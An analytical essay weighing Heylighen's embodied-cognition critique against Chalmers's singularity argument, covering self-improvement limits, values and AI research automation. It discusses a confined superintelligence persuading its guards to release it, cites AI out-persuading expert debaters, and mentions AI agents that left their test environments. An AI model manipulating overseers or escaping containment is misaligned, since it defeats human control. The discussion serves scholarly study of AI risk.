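# Heylighen's "A brain in a vat cannot break out": an embodied-cognition critique of the singularity

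## What Chalmers argued and what Heylighen objected to

*A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), by the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, is about the technological singularity. Here that means an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn, and soon far surpass human intelligence. Heylighen thinks a single AI cut off from the world is very unlikely to get that far, because he believes intelligence depends on constant, rich interaction with one's surroundings. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from the network of people, computers and other technologies that he calls the Global Brain.

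Heylighen was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers. In an article two years earlier, Chalmers had presented the singularity, a topic found mostly on internet forums and in popular books, as an argument that academic philosophers could critique in detail.

### Chalmers's three premises

The reasoning goes back to the statistician I.J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore surpass them at designing machines too. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke this thought into steps, so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He began with three definitions. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most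 intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises, with the names he gave them, are these:

1. Equivalence: AI will exist before long.
2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers therefore concludes that superintelligence is coming. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which are deliberately conservative estimates. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

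Every premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a loss of interest. If machines turn out to lack the capacity to build better machines, that is not a defeater, and the argument is wrong. Heylighen's objection has to be that machines lack this capacity, since he forecasts neither a war nor a ban.

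Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first, based on brain emulation, is that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which will result in AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. For the extension premise, he relied on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He noted that biological reproduction is not extendible, since better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation also stops being extendible once greater accuracy no longer produces more intelligence. Machine learning probably is extendible, because a better algorithm or longer training should yield a better system.

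Amplification applies Good's idea repeatedly. If an AI+ exceeds its makers' intelligence by some margin, it should be able to make a system that exceeds its own intelligence by at least the same margin, and so on up to AI++. This rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

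Chalmers did not claim to have a proof. He described a structural obstacle, in which returns might diminish from one generation of AI systems to the next. He also described a correlation obstacle, in which a self-reinforcing ability such as programming might grow rapidly without improving the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific or social problems. He thought both worries were serious, but guessed that a singularity would more likely fail to happen because humans or machines chose not to continue.

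### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers separately considered how to live through an intelligence explosion. He suggested building the first AI systems inside a virtual world simulated on a computer, where researchers could study their behaviour before deciding whether to give them any access to the real world. He thought this would be safer than giving them physical bodies, which would let them compete with people for space and energy, or injure them. The ideal is a "leakproof" singularity, in which nothing escapes from the virtual world.

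Chalmers himself criticized this ideal. Researchers who merely watch the virtual world already let information out of it. An AI+ that could talk to them might offer to cure diseases in return for access, and an AI++ that had only read human texts could model human psychology well enough to get itself released. Researchers would therefore also have to keep information from going in, which would rule out conversation and human writing and leave as few clues as possible that anyone designed the world. Even then, he concluded, a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would. He still supported the proposal as an imperfect precaution for early AI and AI+, which researchers could gradually relax if the systems proved benign.

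Chalmers also conceded that an intelligence explosion inside a virtual world might be limited, for engineering reasons. The computer running the simulation caps the speed and capacity of everything in it, and simulating a whole physical world takes enormous processing power. Running the agents' minds separately from a simple simulated physics would take less processing power, but it would make it hard for the agents to access and improve their own workings. Heylighen also expects little from a confined AI, but his reason is that it would have too little contact with the real world to become intelligent. The rule against letting information in strengthens his argument, because an AI raised under it would know almost nothing of the real world.

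### What Heylighen means by a brain in a vat

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article over two issues, with Uziel Awret as guest editor. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four commentators who wholeheartedly expected a singularity, about eleven who leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three mild sceptics and about seven thorough sceptics, including Heylighen.

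Heylighen is a research professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and works in cybernetics, the study of how living and artificial systems regulate themselves and pursue goals. He has worked on the idea of the internet as a global brain since the 1990s, and in 2012 he became the first director of the university's Global Brain Institute.

His objection comes from a movement in cognitive science that locates less of thinking in the brain than the classical picture did. In *A Short Primer on Situated Cognition*, Robbins and Aydede (2009) identify three central claims. The first is that cognition is *embodied*, meaning that it depends on the body as well as the brain. Someone who counts on their fingers, for example, uses the hand as a scratchpad. The second is that cognition is *embedded*, meaning that thinking routinely exploits the surroundings. Skilled grocery packers sort items into heavy,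 fragile and in-between piles on the counter before bagging them, so they don't have to work out the arrangement in their heads. The third is that cognition is *extended*, meaning that things outside the body can be parts of the mind. The standard example, from Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998), is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address of a museum where another person would remember it. Because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for others, Clark and Chalmers count what is written in it among his beliefs.

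The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) uses a car to distinguish embedded from extended cognition: a motor is part of what makes something a car, while fuel is only something the car needs to run. On the embedded view, cognition needs its surroundings as a car needs fuel, while on the extended view, some of those surroundings are part of cognition, as the motor is part of the car. Heylighen's case against a confined AI requires only the embedded view, which makes it easier to defend than the extended mind. But it also leaves open the possibility that engineers could supply the AI with what it needs.

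The vat in Heylighen's title differs slightly from the one in the familiar sceptical thought experiment. There, a scientist keeps a brain alive and feeds it signals so convincing that the brain believes it is walking around in an ordinary world, and the puzzle is how anyone can know that they are not in the same position. That brain can interact with its apparent world, since the right sensations come back when it tries to lift an arm. Heylighen's brain is deprived of this interaction, and he asks whether it could be intelligent at all, whatever it believes about its situation. The confined systems in Chalmers's leakproof proposal are closer to the sceptic's brain, because they have simulated bodies and a simulated world to act in. Heylighen therefore has to add that no simulation will be rich enough, and Awret reports him as holding that nobody can successfully simulate senses that evolution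 refined over hundreds of millions of years.

### The charge of Cartesian materialism

Heylighen thinks Chalmers's mistake comes from two assumptions that Chalmers makes without noticing. One is reductionism, the habit of explaining a system by its separate parts and neglecting the relations between them. The other is "Cartesian materialism", which rejects Descartes's claim that the mind is a different substance from the body but still treats the mind as separate. On this view, the mind is software that runs inside the brain, taking input from the rest of the world and sending output to it. This makes it natural to suppose that the software could run just as well in a box.

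The emulation argument does look like this. Chalmers proposes to copy the internal processes of a brain, if necessary down to its microphysics, and expects intelligence to come along with the copy. Elsewhere the charge fits him badly. He writes that an AI need not be a classical computer, or a computational system of any sort, so he is not committed to the mind's being software. For the purposes of the argument he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave, which leaves open where in the system, or outside it, the intelligence comes from. And he is, after all, half of Clark and Chalmers. A philosopher who has argued that a notebook can hold part of a man's mind is an odd person to accuse of shutting the mind up in the skull. (A note to *The Extended Mind* lists its authors in order of how strongly they believe its central thesis, and Chalmers comes second.)

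In his 2010 argument, Chalmers suggests that one way to get beyond human intelligence is to place a brain in an ever more sophisticated environment. He counts a technologically extended mind as AI+ if it is intelligent enough. Awret noticed that this is close to Heylighen's own scenario. Chalmers expected less of it than Heylighen does. He suspected that anything with a biological core would be at best an early stage of the intelligence explosion, because neurons are slow.

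Heylighen's diagnosis is mostly wrong about Chalmers, though it is partly right about one supporting argument, which Chalmers can repair. In his reply, Chalmers points out that engineers can build a body and a culture into an AI, or emulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain.

### The argument in five premises

Without the diagnosis, Heylighen's case comes down to five claims:

1. Intelligence requires rich, continuous interaction with the world, through both sensing and acting.
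2. A confined AI lacks this interaction, and a few simple sensors would not supply it.
3. An intelligent agent needs values to pick out what matters from endless possible considerations, and such values come from evolution, culture and experience.
4. A system that keeps improving itself without new information from outside levels off.
5. The worldwide network of people and machines already has the interaction, the values and the fresh information that a stand-alone AI lacks.

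He concludes that superhuman intelligence is very unlikely to arise in a stand-alone AI and will arise in the network.

Readers have disagreed about which part of Chalmers's article Heylighen's objection applies to. Awret places Heylighen both among those who seem to deny that the brain is a machine people will be able to emulate and among the critics of confinement. Chalmers lists him as one of four sceptics who do not really engage the arguments for the three premises. That is a fair point, since none of those premises involves confining the AI. Chalmers proposed the virtual world as a precaution and was content for progress inside it to be slow. Heylighen's argument is strongest as a criticism of sealed virtual worlds, but in that form it does little to weaken Chalmers's case.

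Heylighen's claim that closed self-improvement levels off would threaten the amplification premise if it held for any AI that redesigns itself, not only for sealed ones. It would then be an instance of the diminishing returns that Chalmers called perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Heylighen's claims about interaction and values could also support a correlation obstacle, in which machines keep getting better at writing programs without getting better at dealing with the world. He does not put his case in these terms, but Chalmers would have had to answer this version premise by premise.

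The problem with the argument is that it shifts from "closed" systems to "stand-alone" ones. A closed system takes in nothing from outside, whereas a stand-alone AI, in Heylighen's usage, is a single, localised system, which can still have cameras, robots, an internet connection and people to talk to. The claims about confinement and levelling off concern closed systems, but the conclusion is about stand-alone ones. Only the remark about simple sensors connects the two, and it leaves open what better sensors, or a great deal of human writing, would do.

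Heylighen is similarly loose about how strongly he states his result. He put "cannot" in his title and wrote in the abstract that superhuman intelligence "can emerge only in a distributed fashion", but in the body of the paper he mostly says that the alternative is very unlikely. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) returns to the stronger wording, claiming that no independent AI can gain real-world understanding by working on itself alone. To justify "cannot", he would need something like a proof. His five claims are generalisations about how minds have worked so far, so they could support "very unlikely" at most. That is a weak reply to Chalmers, who needs only one route to superintelligence to succeed at some point in the next few centuries. Chalmers can grant that a sealed machine would very probably fail and still keep all three of his premises.

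## Does intelligence need a body and a world to act in?

Heylighen's first premise starts from the function of nervous systems, which evolved to control the movements animals make to find food and avoid predators. On this view, reasoning and planning came later and still do the same job of working out what to do next. The abstract of *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* therefore roots intelligence in "a high-bandwidth, sensory-motor interaction with the outside world", meaning a large, constant flow of information in both directions.

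This interaction works by feedback. An agent acts, perceives the result, compares it with its goal, and corrects its next action. It can succeed with only a crude picture of the world, because errors show up quickly and it can correct them before they grow. A bacterium needs no picture at all. Heylighen describes how a swimming bacterium changes direction whenever it senses that food is getting scarcer, and so ends up heading towards the food.

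Without feedback, small errors pile up. Someone who looks at their car across a car park, then shuts their eyes and walks towards it, will stay roughly on course for a few steps and then veer off. Heylighen thinks reasoning goes wrong in the same way. A mind that only reasons from what it already believes can't notice that a belief is false, so its conclusions drift away from reality however carefully it reasons.

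Some biological evidence suggests that acting matters as well as sensing. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, describe how reflex circuits in the spinal cord develop. Muscles twitch spontaneously during sleep, and the resulting sensations adjust the circuits to the body's anatomy. This adjustment depends on feedback from the animal's own movement, and other sensory input does not have the same effect. They also note that nobody has found a bodiless nervous system that shows signs of cognition.

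All of this concerns how animals came to be intelligent. It doesn't follow that every intelligent system has to work the same way, or that the feedback has to come from the physical world. In mathematics, an AI without a body can use a proof-checking program to find out whether its last step was valid. Heylighen now grants that AI has had impressive results in mathematics, which he calls a "closed-world domain". His premise is more plausible if it covers only intelligence in dealing with physical things and other people.

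### Why Heylighen thought a machine could not get enough of the world

The second premise is that a confined AI lacks this interaction and that a few simple sensors would not supply it. In 2012, Heylighen saw bottlenecks in both knowledge and hardware.

A machine that can't explore has to get its knowledge from people, which is slow. Heylighen's examples include CYC, a project begun in 1984 whose staff wrote out common-sense facts for a computer as logical statements, one at a time. Another is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson searched an enormous amount of text, but people had written it, and Watson couldn't check it against the world.

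The obvious remedy is to let the machine find things out for itself, but hardware is the bottleneck. Heylighen thought good sensors and limbs were extremely hard to engineer, and he did not expect anyone to match the eyes, skin and muscles that evolution produced.

### Three different vats

How much the two premises rule out depends on the vat, and the image covers at least three situations.

A *sealed brain* has no contact with anything. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a precursor, a floating man who comes into existence fully formed in empty air, sees nothing, and has his limbs spread so that they don't touch one another. A *brain in a simulated world*, the kind used in sceptical arguments, receives artificial sensations that respond to what it tries to do. A *remotely connected brain* sits in a vat but controls a real body somewhere else. In a 1978 story of this kind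 by Daniel Dennett, he looks at his own brain in its vat and still can't feel that he is there.

Heylighen's first premise counts against the sealed brain but not against the remotely connected one, which sees, walks and bumps into things as other people do, over a longer connection. An AI in a data centre that operated a robot would be in much the same position as the connected brain. The simulated world is the hard case, because whether the premise counts against it depends on how good the simulation is. It is also the case that matters for Chalmers's leakproof proposal.

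In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) asked what it would take to build a vat in which a human brain worked normally. Even keeping the brain alive would be difficult. Blood flow rises and falls locally with neural activity, so the pump and artificial vessels would have to respond to the brain from moment to moment. Much of that activity starts inside the brain, so no outside operator could schedule it. The brain and its life support would have to regulate each other, as a brain and a body do.

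Supplying the sensations is even harder. A device that replaced the eyes would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's attempts to look around. Dennett had already pointed out that the possibilities multiply beyond what the fastest computer could calculate or store. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain artificial organs for sensing and moving, under its own control. By that stage "the so-called vat would be no vat at all", because it would have become a substitute body.

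This is a good argument against the idea that a human brain, or a faithful copy of one, could go on thinking in a tank. It gives Heylighen less support against AI in general. Thompson and Cosmelli are writing about consciousness, which may have different requirements from intelligence, and half of their argument is about life support. A computer program needs electricity and cooling rather than a blood supply, but Heylighen points out that a data centre's hardware and staff take care of those, and that they play no role in the AI's decisions. The point about sensations is also weaker for a machine, since it depends on matching the signals that a human brain normally gets from its body. A program that had learned everything it knew in a simple simulated world would not need that match, although it might be badly prepared for the real one.

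It is also unclear how close the match has to be. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio suspected that a brain fed imitations of bodily signals might have some mind, though not a normal one. Thompson and Cosmelli think an exact match is probably impossible because the brain's activity is too unpredictable, but they leave open whether a rougher match could produce some kind of consciousness. They define a body by how it functions, as a self-sustaining system that controls its own contact with the world, so it need not be made of flesh. Their argument therefore shows at most that a working brain needs a body, which engineers could still try to build.

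### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers made essentially this point in his 2012 reply. If embodiment and culture are crucial to intelligence, he wrote, "AI can simply build them in", for instance by having a robot body and living among other intelligent systems. He added that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing. A critic who thinks intelligence is really understanding can put "understanding" into each premise, and the reasoning still holds.

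Heylighen's view fits better as an objection to the third step of the emulation argument, that emulating the brain would produce AI. On his view, an emulated brain with nothing attached to it would lack what makes a brain intelligent. Awret reads him as apparently rejecting the first two steps, that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it. But Heylighen doesn't need to deny that the brain is a machine, since an engine is a machine too, even though it can't move a car without wheels. Chalmers can then repair the third step by emulating more than the brain, which would take more computing power.

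Heylighen's answer was that hardware is the bottleneck. He thought artificial bodies of the necessary quality were out of reach, as were sufficiently rich simulations. Not everyone in the symposium shared his pessimism. According to Awret's summary, the mathematician Burt Voorhees explored what would follow from exponential advances in artificial senses.

The answer would be serious if Chalmers had promised superintelligence within a few decades, but his deadline is centuries away. He guessed that people could simulate individual brain cells and their connections by 2100, allowed another hundred years for anything else in the brain that matters to intelligent behaviour, and then wrote, "Throw in another century for embodiment and environmental interactions". He admitted that these were rough estimates. Even so, Heylighen would have to show that good artificial bodies are impossible or at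 least several centuries away, and the difficulty of building them in 2012 is poor evidence of that.

### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, a lecture he gave in January 2023, Chalmers (2024) challenges the argument that language models can't think because they have no sensory contact with the things their words refer to. He imagines a "pure thinker", which thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. Such a being could presumably judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

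Chalmers then looks for a hidden reason why this should be impossible. Theories of embodied cognition could supply one, but only in a strong form, which holds that *all* thinking partly consists of bodily processes. He finds the weak form, which holds that *some* thinking does, much more plausible. He also favors the weak form of theories that tie thought to movement and of the extended mind. He notes that his own paper with Clark assumes that some thinking goes on without outside help.

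A pure thinker still could not fully grasp what "red" or "loud" means, or know how to ride a bicycle. It arguably could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect it to him. Language would remove some of these limits. If the thinker could also read and write, it could learn the name "Obama" from people whose use of it goes back to the man himself, as most newspaper readers did.

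Heylighen could accept nearly all of this. Chalmers argues about what is possible in principle, and he concedes that a human born without working senses, including bodily ones, would very likely never develop the ability to think. That is close to Heylighen's point about how intelligence arises.

The empirical part of Chalmers's lecture is more awkward for Heylighen. Chalmers reports that the text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the version that also handled images typically got equal or very similar results on law exams and other standardized tests. He also cites studies by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, which suggest that a model trained on text about colours or spatial directions represents them in nearly the same arrangement as a model that also has images. We would expect a bigger difference if contact with the world were the main ingredient of intelligence.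 Heylighen could fairly answer that pictures are only more input, and that training on millions of photographs does not give a model the interaction with the world that he asked for.

### Four claims from 2012

Heylighen also made some more specific claims about machines, and these have had fourteen years to go right or wrong.

Heylighen expected a confined AI to become at best an expert system, a program that answers specialised questions in a narrow field. In his 2026 paper, he describes the answers of language models as "virtually indistinguishable from the ones produced by an intelligent human" with wide expertise. He says users can talk with the models about practically any topic, and the models draw on immensely more knowledge than any individual has. The models acquired most of that knowledge by predicting missing or upcoming words in billions of texts, without anyone entering it fact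 by fact, so the knowledge bottleneck is gone, at least in the form that held back CYC.

This refutes the claim for an AI without a body. The claim is still untested for a truly sealed AI, because the strict version of Chalmers's virtual world would have kept out all that human writing. Language models also depend, as Watson did, on what people have already written.

Heylighen also claimed that such a machine would wait passively for questions. He still thinks so, writing that language models are "only active while they are processing an input" and that their internal settings do not change after training. That fairly describes a model by itself, but developers now run models as agents, in which a surrounding program passes the result of each step back to the model as its next input. A single instruction can therefore start a long stretch of work. An agent that writes software can run it,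 read the error message, and try again. This is the feedback loop of Heylighen's first premise, with a computer system in place of the physical world. AI agents have even left the test environments their developers had put them in, though they had tools and network links, so they were not cut off from the world like a brain in a vat.

Heylighen's claim that robots barely reached the level of insects was better supported, and progress here has been slower. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers through ordinary city traffic, where they have to anticipate what pedestrians and other drivers will do. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not encountered in training. Language models have helped. Chalmers mentions work suggesting that what a text-only model has learned is surprisingly easy to adapt for controlling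 a body. Robots are hard to rank against insects, however, because a housefly could not drive a taxi but can find its own food and land upside down on the ceiling without needing people to maintain it.

Heylighen now accepts that a robot body could in principle give an AI a grasp of what words mean beyond their dictionary definitions. His objection now is that robots lack vulnerability, because they are made of hard, inert material and only need to recharge their batteries, whereas an organism has to keep its metabolism going or die. This is a reason to doubt that robots have feelings, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could learn to act competently.

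Chalmers feared that a confined superintelligence would persuade people to let it out. Heylighen thought the idea of an AI manipulating its makers was close to "paranoid fantasy". If intelligence comes from dealing with the world, a program that has only read about people ought to be bad at influencing them.

AI is good at persuading people by text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6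 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, the canvassers and the AI each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for over several years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. Chalmers had in mind something slightly different, a machine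 that understands human psychology well enough to find the right thing to say. The results also suggest that making a confined AI write slowly and briefly would be a simple precaution for anyone guarding it.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would offer little protection if an AI were trying to persuade a guard to let it out, because it would only have to succeed once.

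None of the four experiments tested whether an AI could persuade a guard who had been told to keep it confined, and changing a stranger's mind about a policy, or getting them to give up a few pence, falls far short of that. But "paranoid fantasy" was too dismissive. Systems without bodies, which learned about people mostly from text, are now better than expert humans at changing minds in a written conversation, and a confined AI would most likely communicate with its makers in writing.

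## Values, relevance and the limits of self-improvement

Even an AI with a good body and a world to explore would have to decide what to pay attention to. Someone who slides a cup of coffee across a desk also changes the cup's shadow and its distance from the Moon, but only needs to think about whether the coffee will spill. AI researchers and philosophers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of picking out the few considerations that matter. Heylighen's third premise is that only an agent with values can overcome this problem. He uses "values" to mean any consistent preference for some outcomes over others, including an animal's liking for sweet food and a person's belief in fairness.

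In his 2026 paper, Heylighen uses chess to show the size of the problem. About 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns give roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. No computer could examine them all, and outside chess there is no limit to what might happen next.

A program can choose well without examining every possibility. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s by looking at a tiny fraction of the possible games, guided by a rough estimate of how good each position is. Heylighen can call that estimate a value, and he is right that a program needs some guide of this kind. It is harder to say where a machine would get such values for dealing with the real world.

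Heylighen argues that engineers can't program values into an AI, because people can't fully state what they care about. A shopper might weigh two dozen criteria, such as price, safety and elegance, without being able to say how much each one counts, and would rely on others without noticing. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he would want to eat. Heylighen also argues that values can't develop in isolation, because nothing would weed out bad preferences. Animals spit out bitter berries because such berries were often poisonous, and animals that enjoyed them tended to die.

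That last claim is too strong for worlds with clear rules. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing only against themselves. They could learn which positions to aim for because the rules determine who has won. The claim is more plausible for everyday life, which has no such rules.

Chalmers found the point about values intriguing, since a shortage of them might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. But the only reason he found in Heylighen's paper to expect a shortage was that values require a rich environment. An AI that has such an environment would therefore not face the shortage. This reply is enough to answer the premise as Heylighen stated it in 2012.

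### Values learned from text

Heylighen now accepts that language models have got around the frame problem. When a model predicts how a text continues, it gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most. Since people mostly write about what matters to them, a plausible continuation is usually a relevant one. The model picks up moral preferences in the same way. After the words "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to continue with "morally wrong" than with "a type of motor sport". Further training on human feedback strengthens these preferences. The model could copy its values from people, so nobody had to write them down as rules and the model didn't have to evolve them.

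This is a large concession, because in 2012 Heylighen counted the lack of values against any stand-alone AI, and now such a system can have them if people let it read. He still thinks it lacks goals of its own. An organism has to keep itself alive, which gives it reasons to act. He calls language models "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from others, namely their users.

It is hard to see how this would prevent an intelligence explosion. An AI doesn't need its own reasons for designing a better AI if somebody asks it to, and AI companies already ask this of their AIs. A more serious worry is that values copied from text might not be good enough for research. A researcher has to judge which untried idea deserves the next month of work, while texts record what people have already found important.

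### Does closed self-improvement level off?

Heylighen's fourth premise is that a system which keeps improving itself without new information from outside will level off. One of his examples in 2012 was taking square roots repeatedly. Starting from 100, this gives 10, then about 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and so on, ever closer to 1, which is a fixed point because it is its own square root. Heylighen expected closed systems in general to settle into an attractor in this way.

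Heylighen also considered a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run efficiently. If applied to its own code, it might improve by a factor of 2 in the first round, 1.3 in the second and 1.1 in the third. He also cited artificial-life simulations, in which digital organisms mutate and compete inside a computer. These tend to produce new forms for a while and then stagnate. Open systems can avoid stagnation because they keep receiving something from outside, as a flame receives fuel and air.

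The arithmetic example depends entirely on the choice of operation. Squaring 100 repeatedly gives 10,000, then 100 million, and so on without limit. Squaring uses no more outside information than taking square roots, so being closed can't be what makes the numbers settle down.

The compiler's gains multiply to 2.86. If they kept shrinking at about the same rate, with each percentage gain a third of the one before, the total would level off at around 3. But gains can shrink every round without producing a ceiling. If the first round improves a system by a factor of 2, the second by 1.5, the third by 1.33, and the *n*th by 1 + 1/*n*, then after *N* rounds the system is *N* + 1 times as good as at the start, so 99 rounds make it 100 times as good. There is a ceiling only if the percentage gains have a finite sum over infinitely many rounds, and Heylighen's three numbers are consistent with either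 a finite or an infinite sum.

A real compiler would stop improving even sooner than Heylighen's example suggests. Compiling itself can make it run faster, but it still applies the same rules for improving programs, so compiling itself a second time produces the same compiler. An AI that redesigns itself could change those rules.

One version of the fourth premise is certainly true. A computer with a fixed memory, no input and no source of randomness has only finitely many states, so it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever, though its attractor may be a long cycle rather than a single state. But one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, and the proof is no reason to think the system will stop improving anywhere near the human level. Heylighen concedes that the early gains might be enough to reach AI++, and Chalmers's argument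 goes no further than that.

The artificial-life simulations are better evidence than the arithmetic because they are actual closed systems that stopped producing anything new. But their worlds are very simple, and the organisms may have run out of useful ways to evolve.

### How quickly do the returns diminish?

Chalmers needed his proportionality thesis to show that each generation of AI can design a significantly better one, but he knew the thesis might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%.

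He needs the thesis to hold for only one type of AI, and only until it reaches superintelligence, which he suggests might mean 100 times human intelligence. At 10% improvement per generation, that would take 49 generations. He also expects small advantages in design ability to have large effects, since Turing helped invent the computer and an average person would have produced nothing comparable. And a designer can move directly to a promising design that is quite different from the current one, without improving the system in small steps. These are reasons to take the thesis seriously, but the example of one gifted inventor is weak evidence of how machines would compare with their successors.

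The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had ruled this out by definition, because each generation in his argument must exceed the previous one by at least a fixed amount, δ. That answers the objection as McDermott phrased it, but it doesn't show that such generations will exist. If the gains shrink below δ, the chain stops. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis is the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

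He also argued that even if AI came close to the limits of good design, there could be more copies of it, running faster. A being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would, he said, be far beyond us. A good reply, which Heylighen doesn't make, is that most of the project's money went to plants for producing uranium and plutonium, which would not have run any faster if the physicists had thought faster.

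Forecasters now often discuss the same problem in terms of a number called *r*, which measures how many times software capability doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as capable. If *r* is 0.5, the total research has to quadruple for capability to double.

As long as people do the research, better software does not automatically lead to more of it. Once AI does the research, doubling the AI's capability roughly doubles the speed of research, and 1 becomes the critical value of *r*. At exactly 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the AI works twice as fast, so doublings arrive at a steady pace. The series 2, 1.5, 1.33 and so on has an *r* of 1 if every round takes the same amount of research. Above 1, the doublings speed up. With an *r* of 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the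 last, so progress can accelerate even when every improvement is harder than the one before. Below 1, the doublings slow down, and with an *r* of 0.5 each takes twice as long as the last.

Nobody knows whether the real value is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. AI research also has a bottleneck like the one at the Manhattan Project. It requires experiments, which need chips, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to try to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. One analysis suggested that they can, but another found that they can't once the growing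 size of frontier experiments is taken into account.

### How well AI does AI research

Part of the process that Chalmers and Heylighen argued about can now be observed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

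This improvement is rapid, but it cannot yet continue without people. If all tasks took equally long and agents did their 46% instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so research would go less than twice as fast. The figures also concern tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they are little evidence of whether agents could choose the tasks themselves.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of judgment. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble a model's usual data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web.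 Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and proposed hypotheses much like the ones the human authors had started with. Then they abandoned the ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders considered most damaging, but listed them alongside numerous minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

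Heylighen cites this study as early evidence that AI agents do worse than people on open-ended questions, even with plenty of computing power. It supports his third premise better than his fourth. The agents weren't closed systems, since they could search the web and run new experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They struggled to tell which criticisms and ideas mattered, which is the frame problem that Heylighen says such systems have sidestepped.

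The evidence is limited because there were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result wasn't peculiar to one model. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended research of this kind, as opposed to improving systems against a clear measure of success. If a clear measure is usually enough, agents could greatly speed up AI development without being able to write a good conference paper.

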